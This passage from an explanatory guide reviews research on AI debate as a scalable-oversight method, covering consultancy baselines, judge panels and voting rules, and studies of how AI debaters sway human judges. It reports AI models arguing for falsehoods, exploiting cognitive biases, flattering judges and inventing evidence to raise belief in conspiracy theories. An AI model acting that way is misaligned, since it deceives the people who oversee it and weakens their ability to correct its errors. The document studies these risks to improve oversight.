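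Comparing debate with consultancy is a tougher test than comparing it with a judge who has no help, but the result depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Suppose a judge accepts whatever the AI system argues. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so if it picks the correct one 90% of the time, the judge is also right 90% of the time. In assigned consultancy, the organiser makes the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the same judge is right 50% of the time. A debate that produces 84% accuracy would therefore be 34 points better than assigned consultancy but 6 points worse than open consultancy.

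Open consultancy is closer to how people usually use an AI assistant. An organiser who tests it should report two results, one for questions where the AI chose correctly and one for questions where it did not. The gullible judge in the example would score 100% and 0%, and a single average would not show that difference. A Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* argues in the comments on that post that the judge's answer is still worth measuring in open consultancy, because it determines the feedback an AI would receive in training.

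Even assigned consultancy may fail to represent a dangerous adviser. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Its arguments for wrong answers were so poor that they gave it away, and a debate has little to add when the lone adviser is that unconvincing. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer, by contrast, deceived their judges 40% of the time.

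*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) introduces a comparison called double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's work and the judge reads both cases side by side. Only the exchange is missing, so any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the rebuttals. *Confirmation bias* notes that double consultancy was the strongest of the consultancy baselines in that research. It can also save an organiser time, because two separate briefs are quicker to produce and read than three rounds of argument.

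### Why the first experiments found no benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers access to the story and 90 seconds to answer each question. Some also saw short excerpts that human writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the excerpts and one written argument for each side. The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts, so adding the arguments did not help.

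The obvious objection to the earlier experiment was that neither side had replied to the other. In the follow-up, which supplied the alien ship example, Parrish and colleagues added counterarguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rewarding judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure made them more cautious, but the arguments still did not help.

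Michael and colleagues then obtained the first clear positive result on these stories. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. The human result only narrowly passes the usual test of significance, and the groups were not perfectly matched because the researchers introduced consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project.

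They suggest three reasons why their debates worked and the earlier ones did not:

- The debaters always had to expect another round, so a lie was riskier.
- The judge could ask questions.
- The judge could not look at the story.

Khan and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second reason, because questions made no difference to their human judges. The results also weaken the first, because those judges reached 88% accuracy with a fixed limit of three rounds. The most convincing explanation is that the story was hidden from the judges, since a judge who can skim the text has another source of information and may pay less attention to the debaters.

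The two studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues' baseline judges already had the excerpts chosen by both sides, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' baseline judges, who scored 60%, had no evidence of any kind. When Khan and colleagues separated quotations from arguments, their AI judge did best with the quotations alone, which is consistent with Parrish and colleagues' finding about excerpts. Much of debate's benefit on this task may therefore come from having two opponents search the same text for evidence. An organiser could easily test this by showing some judges only the quotations.

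In 2024, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debate then beat consultancy for human judges both without questions (p = 0.001) and with them (p = 0.048), an effect that GPT-4 had not produced a year earlier. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. These gains came from selecting among drafts, without further training of the debaters.

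### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In all these successes, the debaters had read something that the judge had not. Later in 2024, the Google DeepMind team tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) groups their work with that of Michael and Khan and their colleagues, and reports the same overall pattern, with judges more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time.

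Compared with a judge working alone, debate gave mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, the lead author of the 2023 experiment, says that debate produced no positive results on closed-book tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Debaters on such tests have no story to quote from, so they can offer only reasoning, and a weaker judge may be unable to tell good reasoning from bad.

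People may judge debates better than AI models do. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their answers after debates but weaker AI models did not. An organiser who tests a debate procedure on AI judges should therefore be wary of assuming that people will respond the same way.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People who vote on public questions often have a stake in the answer, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In a 2025 experiment, people in the United States who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They did so after a debate between two AI advisers or after consultancy with one. GPT-4o played all the advisers.

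Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy on both topics, by 4% to 10%, and the judges' confidence matched their accuracy better. On COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. The researchers suggest that the mainstream group benefited from hearing competing evidence. They also report that debate reduced harmful reversals, in which a judge gives up a correct belief. A lone consultant arguing for a falsehood has an easier task, because nobody reminds the judge why the original belief was right.

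The difference between the two groups is much less certain than it looks from the percentages. Under consultancy, the odds that a person with mainstream beliefs judged a claim correctly were 0.70 times those of a sceptic (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10). Under debate, they were 1.10 times those of a sceptic (0.71 to 1.71). Neither ratio differs significantly from 1, and the two ratios don't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.13). The experiment supports debate over consultancy for people with strong beliefs, but it does not establish which group gains more from debate.

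The researchers also had two language models rate the transcripts for how the AI advisers argued. By these ratings, debaters pointed to conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. Both rarely made emotional appeals or tried to build rapport, so this was a fairly mild test of whether debate can withstand manipulation.

A second part of the study replaced the human judges with AI models. Some of these models received a persona, a description that matched a human participant's age, gender, education, location, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy after debate was as follows:

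| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| Human participants | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters could not see | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters could see | 78.5% |

The agreement figures are evidence against using persona judges as substitutes for a real audience. After debates, GPT-4o with a persona reached the same verdict as the matching person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without a persona. Two judges with accuracies of about 78% and 70% would agree on roughly 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas raised accuracy but did not improve the match with particular people after debates, though they did after consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

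### Information gaps and skill gaps

The evidence for debate is strongest when the debaters have read something the judge has not. Khan and colleagues call this information asymmetry and distinguish it from capability asymmetry, in which the debaters are better at the task. Their experiment, like that of Michael and colleagues, created only information asymmetry. Its judges could understand every sentence of the story once they were shown it.

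Under those conditions, debate saves the judge a lot of reading. In the debates between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average and came within 8.5 percentage points of the best accuracy that Michael and colleagues thought possible. A manager deciding what a 300-page contract allows is in a similar position, because the answer is in the document, the debaters can quote it, and the manager can understand the relevant clause. But the experiments used short stories with agreed answers, and the answer in a contract may be spread over many clauses that no short quotation captures.

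When the debaters are more skilled than the judge, the judge can read the entire problem and still not know who is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this with AI judges that see the problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument. Its title indicates that debate helped. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap, but success in every game fell as the gap widened. A debate that works with today's models may therefore stop working with their successors unless the judge improves too.

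Researchers have begun to change the format for judges who are much weaker than the debaters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work together to find the exact point on which their answers differ, and the judge checks only that point. The method raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%. An organiser can add a similar step to an otherwise unchanged debate by asking both debaters, before the last round, to agree on one fact or calculation that would settle the dispute, which the judge can then look up or redo. If the debaters cannot agree on one, the judge has to decide by the quality of the reasoning, and debate has not reliably beaten a judge working alone on tasks of that kind.

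## After the debate: voting at once or discussing again

When an AI debate ends, a panel of judges can vote straight away or talk first. A secret vote keeps each judge's conclusion separate, so one person's mistake doesn't spread. Talking lets judges correct one another, but it also lets a majority pressure a member who is right into changing their vote. Carro and colleagues compared these options, first with people and then with panels of AI models, in an October 2026 paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

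### What human judges did

The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In the true statement about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, the country funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable, which sounds right to anyone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers first asked participants about that general belief, and kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal.

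Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Some then joined a text chat of two to four people, which a neutral coordinator closed after 3 to 10 minutes. Others chatted with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. For a separate group, consultancy with a single AI replaced the debate. The analysis covers 507 human judgements, and the table shows the share of correct answers at each stage.

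| Procedure | Sample | At the start | After the AI's arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, judged alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
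| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

People who judged a debate alone became significantly more accurate (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, although it raised average confidence from 57 to 73. In another condition, participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related statement. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

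The 16-point improvement probably overstates the effect of debate. The people who judged alone happened to start at 41.3%, well below the other groups, and so had more room to improve. Participants in the two discussion conditions did exactly the same thing until the debate ended, and by then they had improved by only 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. Debate still did much more good than harm. Of the 167 people who started with the wrong answer, 58 corrected it (35%), while 25 of the 157 who started with the right answer gave it up (16%). The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because chance could easily produce a gap of 57.6% to 48.8% between groups of this size.

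The researchers deliberately kept starting accuracy low so that the debate would have many mistakes to correct. A committee that knows its subject would start with fewer mistakes and more right answers that a debate could overturn. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them.

Discussion with other people barely changed how many participants were right. Of the 127, 80 were right before they talked and 79 afterwards, as six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so a group that talks after a debate may feel surer without having better grounds. The small improvement after discussion with AI models was not statistically significant.

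Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of any procedure with several judges, but the voting groups gained more because they started lower. The researchers formed these 72 groups after the experiment from people who had read the same debate, and used the answers they had given before any discussion as their votes. The groups' final accuracy was 62.5%, almost the same as the 62.2% of people who had talked and close to the 61.3% reported for individual judges after a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the debate, and counting votes added about one point.

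Members' initial beliefs mattered far more than the method of counting votes. Groups in which most members started with the right general belief reached the right answer 83.3% of the time after the debate. Groups in which most started with the wrong one did so 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4%, but were still more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

### How much a majority vote can add

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about judges who decide independently. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. Together these give the earlier figure of about 65% for the majority. As more such judges join the panel, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

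Judges who have all read the same debate are not independent in this sense. If the debater with the right answer missed the decisive fact, every judge lacks it. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) separate two sources of error. The shared evidence may mislead even an ideal reader, and each judge may misread it. They prove that as more judges join, the majority's accuracy approaches but does not exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

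Their model makes the limit easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that the debate is not misleading, and p the probability that a judge reads it as an ideal reader would. A single judge is then right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), where the second term covers judges who misread a misleading debate and so reach the right answer. If q is 70% and p is 75%, each judge is right 60% of the time, as in the first example. A majority of three judges agrees with the ideal reader 84.4% of the time, so their verdict is right 63.8% of the time. The last column of the table shows a harder case, in which judges read well (p = 91.7%) but more debates are misleading (q = 62%).

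| Judges | Independent judges | Same debate, sound 70% of the time | Same debate, sound 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 67.2% | 62.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The human results fit this pattern but don't prove it. If three independent judges were each right 61.3% of the time, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues found 62.5%, but with only 72 groups, the difference could be chance.

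An organiser with seven judges may therefore gain more by improving the evidence than by adding an eighth judge. One way is to run two or three separate debates on the same question, preferably with different AI models, and show each judge only one. A fact missing from one debate may then come up in another. No experiment described here has tested this.

### When talking first helps

When most judges are likely to be wrong, a majority vote makes a wrong decision more likely. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, found that discussion can help such a group. Their participants judged whether statements were true, and half of the statements were claims by real politicians. Small groups decided by majority vote, with or without a free-form chat beforehand. Chatting made groups more accurate on hard statements, which individuals tended to get wrong, and less accurate on easy ones.

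Discussion is most useful when one member can show the others that an answer is right. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021), 1,958 visitors to science fairs in France worked on problems alone and then talked with their neighbours. In one problem, a baguette and a candy cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the candy. Many people answer that the candy costs 10 cents, but anyone who hears the right answer, 5 cents, can check it by adding. Discussion improved both individual answers and the majority's answer on problems like this. On factual questions, such as how many goals teams scored at the 2010 World Cup, it improved individual estimates, while the crowd's average either improved or stayed the same. Everyone worked alone before talking, so the extra time may explain part of the improvement. But in an earlier experiment described in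 the paper, people who talked improved faster than people who could only see their neighbours' answers. A majority supported the right answer in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards.

Neither of these studies involved AI. Their participants had not heard a debate, so the chat was their first chance to hear an opposing argument. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had already read three rounds of argument from each side and, as non-experts, had little to add. This may be why discussion did not help them, but the experiment did not test this.

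Members who hold facts of their own, however, need to talk before voting. In the hiring task from the first section, each of the three members initially prefers a different candidate, so an immediate vote would end in a three-way tie. Groups with an AI devil's advocate often need this discussion too, because the AI may know less than the members do. A panel can skip it only if everyone has already seen the important evidence during the debate.

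### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheaper than people, so developers who train models through debate would use them for most verdicts. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven judges and assigned each judge a general belief that was either right or wrong. On each panel, the judges with one kind of belief outnumbered the others by one. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge had a made-up demographic profile.

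| Panel and procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Three uniform judges, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three uniform judges, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three uniform judges, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven uniform judges, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
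| Three mixed judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The free-discussion rows count individual judges, and the others count panel decisions. Neither voting method improved accuracy significantly, and seven judges did no better than three. With three uniform judges, forcing them to agree was significantly worse than any other procedure. Most of the harm occurred in panels where the majority held the right belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during discussion.

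Part of this harm may come from the scoring. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, as about 16 of the 386 panels (4.1%) did. The number of correct panels fell by only 19, so if most of the deadlocked panels had a correct majority beforehand, this scoring rule explains much of the fall. In practice, an organiser could treat a deadlock as a reason to investigate further, which is safer than a wrong verdict.

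Discussion also produced conformity. In panels of three uniform judges, 25.1% of outnumbered judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. When the rules demanded consensus, 53.8% of outnumbered judges gave way. Whether this helped depended on who was outnumbered, as the figures for free discussion show:

| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up the right answer | Outnumbered judges who adopted the right answer |
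|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven uniform judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, the pressure to conform spread more errors than it corrected. In the first row, the judges who were right reported more confidence than those who were wrong, yet gave way more often. The gap between 25.8% and 17.7% is not statistically significant, though. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, and that reversal is significant with seven judges but not with three.

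The evidence for mixed panels is promising but incomplete. Mixed panels were more accurate than uniform panels before discussion, and they differed in both models and demographic profiles, so either difference could explain the result. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting in mixed panels. Discussion raised the accuracy of individual judges in panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but a vote before the discussion might have been just as accurate.

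These figures are not a reliable forecast of how people behave. The AI judges were told to hold a belief but to revise it for good reasons, and some may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second. Discussion led almost equal numbers of human judges towards and away from the right answer. The human participants were also strangers in a short text chat, so they had less reason to give way than colleagues of a powerful chair would have.

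Other work on AI models supports voting before discussion, although the models in these studies solve problems together, without assigned sides or a separate judge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares how much models gain from voting on their answers with how much they gain from discussing them, and attributes most of the gain to the majority vote. One small model averaged 72.1% across seven tests alone and 76.9% when several copies voted. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) finds that majority pressure discourages models from correcting themselves. Models that started in a correct majority almost always stayed right, so discussion could improve results mainly by overturning incorrect majorities.

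Majority voting is bad at finding errors. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of AI models looked for mistakes in other models' reasoning. In four mixed panels, a majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the mistakes, although it raised few false alarms. Discussion under a moderator gave a better overall balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms. Voting misses mistakes because it discards a flaw that only one judge has seen, even if the others would recognise it once someone pointed it out. If each of three judges has an independent 40% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but two or more will do so only 35% of the time.

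### Weighting votes by confidence

A simple majority vote counts a guess the same as a well-founded conclusion. The easiest way to weight votes is to add up the confidence ratings behind each answer. If one judge votes for A with confidence 90 and two vote for B with confidence 40 and 45, B wins a simple vote two to one, but A wins the weighted vote 90 to 85.

Whether A ought to win depends on what the ratings mean. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, describe the best rule for judges who decide independently and know exactly how likely they are to be right. It gives each vote the weight

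w = ln(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the judge's probability of being right. A judge at 50% has a weight of 0, one at 90% has 2.20, and one at 99% has 4.60.

The ratings in the example cannot be used as probabilities in this formula, because someone who thinks B is only 40% likely should vote for A. If 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, then ratings of 90, 40 and 45 correspond to probabilities of 95%, 70% and 72.5%. The weight for A is 2.94 and the combined weight for B is 1.82, so A still wins. But if the first judge's rating were 80, B would win by 85 to 80 if the ratings were added up, while A would win by 2.20 to 1.82 under the formula. An organiser who wants to use weights should ask for a probability between 50% and 100%, and choose the formula before anyone votes.

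Meyen and colleagues tested weighting under favourable conditions. In seven groups of three, students watched rapid sequences of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Each member saw a different sequence, so their evidence was independent. After discussion, the groups were right 76.2% of the time. Applying the formula to their private ratings gave the same accuracy, while a simple majority of their private votes gave 66.7%. The advantage of weighting would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the experimenters designed half of the scenarios so that one confident member should outweigh two unsure ones. Still, the result suggests that discussion sometimes works by giving confident members more influence, which a weighted ballot can also do.

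Conditions for weighting votes by confidence are less favourable after an AI debate, because one persuasive falsehood can make several judges confident at once. In the groups that Carro and colleagues formed, weighting produced the right answer in 47 of 72 cases and a simple majority did so in 45, a negligible difference. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* also reports no advantage from weighting in groups of three, although weighting helped in most other group sizes up to eight.

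Confidence is more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Among human judges in the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of answers with a confidence rating of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just over a quarter of the answers met it. The organiser should collect these ratings before any discussion, because discussion raised confidence without raising accuracy.

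AI judges' confidence ratings should be treated with more caution. *ReConcile* (2023), the source of the weighting method that Carro and colleagues adapted, warns that language models report high confidence almost regardless of the answer, and adjusts the scores before using them. Adjustment cannot fix ratings that track something other than correctness. In the panels Carro and colleagues studied, an AI judge's confidence was 10 points higher when its answer matched its assigned belief, but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct.

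### Setting up the ballots

For a factual question, an organiser can combine these findings into a procedure with two private ballots and an optional third:

1. **Before the debate**, each judge privately records an answer and a probability, as a single judge would.
2. **After the debate**, each judge votes again before anyone speaks. Judges also list any error or missing fact that they think could change the verdict.
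3. **If there is a reason to talk**, the judges discuss the question and then vote privately once more.

The second ballot should normally decide the matter, because discussion after a debate takes time and has not been shown to improve verdicts. Further discussion would be justified if a judge has listed a flaw that the others can check, if members know relevant facts that the debaters did not, or if the simple and weighted counts disagree, as in the example with ratings of 90, 40 and 45. In that last case, the organiser can ask the confident judge for the evidence behind the rating, which seems fairer than letting one member outvote two. Formal weights would also give members a reason to exaggerate their confidence, and the rules of many boards and committees do not allow weighted votes.

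If the judges do talk, they should not have to agree. The organiser should announce in advance which ballot will count, so that whoever runs the meeting can't pick the result they prefer. When discussion reverses the majority, the record should include the fact or argument that changed people's minds. If nobody can name one, the judges may simply have followed each other, and the earlier ballot is the better guide.

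## How argument can mislead the people who judge it

How well a group votes depends on how well its members judge the arguments they hear. A skilled arguer may win by sounding more fluent, thorough or certain than the other side, so adding argument before a vote may lead voters to make more mistakes.

Argument can make judges less accurate even if lies are no more convincing than the truth. Suppose a judge who hears no arguments is right 70% of the time. After a debate, the judge sides with the better presenter in 40% of cases, and the better presenter is right half the time. The judge decides the other 60% as before, so accuracy falls to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. The debate improves accuracy only if it brings out enough useful facts to more than make up those eight points. Debate theory assumes that it will, on the grounds that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

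### Rhetoric in a two-sided debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this objection to AI debate. In the experiment, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit, but could not read the story itself. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judge chose between them. A correct choice earned a $0.50 bonus.

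In most of the debates, one side argued in a style that targeted a known weakness in human judgement. The four weaknesses were anchoring (giving too much weight to what one hears first), verbosity bias (mistaking length for quality), fallacy oversight (missing faulty logic) and pro-jargon bias (mistaking technical language for expertise). The manipulative side accused the culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. This let the researchers separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

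Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That is half the difference between the last two rows of this table:

| Which side was manipulative | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. Only 72 to 76 judges saw each type, so none of the estimates was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment cannot show which type is the most dangerous.

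A majority vote can magnify a shift of this size. Suppose each of seven judges is equally likely to choose either side, and manipulation raises each judge's chance of choosing one side to 58.6%. If they judge independently, that side wins the vote 68% of the time.

Few judges recognised the manipulation. When the researchers asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a clean one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulative side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Judges who said they were familiar with the bias followed it just as often as the others. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

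### How far the result reaches

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore came from rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But a system that learned judge hacking in training could exceed that figure, because it would have far more chances to find what works on people.

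The first row of the table shows that first speakers did no better with manipulation than without it, so the whole visible effect came from second speakers. This may be chance, since the clean debates had only 72 judges, but it makes the 8.6-point average an unreliable estimate of what any one debater would gain.

The judges also performed close to chance even without manipulation. In the clean debates, about 51% named the culprit. This may be partly because the researchers paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. People with little idea of the answer are probably easier to sway than the judges in the reading-comprehension experiments, who could rely on verified quotations and reached 88% accuracy.

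Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each story, and the two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier than the other two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports an advantage for the second debater instead. This conflict is another reason to randomise the order.

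### What an opponent who can reply might change

The opponents in these debates never responded to the manipulation, because their speeches were the same as in the versions without it. An opponent who could respond would have good reason to explain a technical term in plain words, point out a gap in the logic or show that a long speech repeats one point.

This would help only if judges took notice. Judges who correctly named the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were asked to name that side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The judges were also no better at identifying the manipulative side (52% against 51%).

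The debates that Carro and colleagues ran are somewhat encouraging, because both sides could reply freely and people corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. But neither debater was told to exploit a particular bias. An opponent who can reply freely could also adopt the same tricks, and two manipulative debaters might cancel each other out or leave the judge with less evidence than before. Researchers could test this by running the same manipulated debates twice, once with the opponent's speeches fixed and once with an opponent that can respond.

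### Judges who expect the AI to be right

People who trust an AI too much can judge wrongly even when it isn't manipulating them. *Confirmation bias*, a paper on scalable oversight published at the AAAI conference in 2026, studied judges who knew that an AI system was usually right. However, it tested simpler methods than a debate with several turns.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they:

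1. gave a probability for each answer,
2. read GPT-4's answer and revised the probability,
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online,
4. gave a final probability.

The researchers told the participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which the same AI had written.

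Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from the AI. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if a search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Here it often would not have, because experts thought that, for the questions the AI got wrong, only 39% of its suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

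The longer version of *Confirmation bias* adds a group of ten people who did the research without AI help. They were right 73% of the time on average. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and the best two (90% and 88%) beat all 106. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers recruited them separately. Still, we would expect the narrow spread in the main experiment if most participants there deferred to the AI.

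It is reasonable for a judge to defer to an adviser that is right three times in four, but a judge who does so cannot catch the adviser's errors, as oversight is meant to do. Judges who recorded a probability before seeing the AI's answer still had this problem.

An earlier experiment in the same paper came closer to debate. Its 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half first read one AI-written argument for each answer. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant difference. But when the AI's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result suggests that a case for each side can help keep people from trusting the AI when it is wrong, even without rebuttals.

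### When a lone AI argues for a falsehood

Experiments on AI persuasion usually involve one AI and no opponent, so they are closer to consultancy or an AI devil's advocate than to AI debate.

A quiz experiment shows the damage most clearly, because its questions had right answers and some people took the quiz alone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave the other quiz takers a chat partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

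| Chat partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| A paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. The average of Claude's two figures is about 69%, so people did no better with an AI that argued for the truth half the time than they did alone.

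In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against, so the truth had no clear advantage. Newer models can be more persuasive. With permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

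When GPT-4o rebutted its earlier false claims in a second conversation, belief fell to about three points below where it had started. This is good news for debate because it shows that people will listen to a reply. But the researchers had first told participants that the AI had misled them. A debater who says the same about an opponent lacks the researchers' authority, and the judge may suspect both sides equally.

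People seem to respond mainly to what looks like evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and the AI's effect shrank substantially only when it was told to persuade without facts and arguments. An opponent can check a claimed fact more easily than it can counter a general impression. Without an opponent, a judge may not be able to tell an invented fact from a real one.

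### Warning signs

An organiser can look for signs that presentation is influencing a verdict, although most of the evidence for them is correlational:

- **The judge's reasons describe the arguing.** One judge in the detective experiment chose the innocent colonel because that side was "more persuasive" about the large pockets of his suit. The better clue was a set of heel marks. For this story, 85% of judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others.
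- **The judge becomes more confident but cannot name a new fact.** This happened in the online research experiment when people took the absence of a contradiction as support.
- **A debater flatters the judge.** Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.
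- **A debater relies on absolute words such as "completely" and "totally".** In the quiz experiment, persuaders who used more of these words won more agreement, and Claude used them more than people did.

### Safeguards that experiments support

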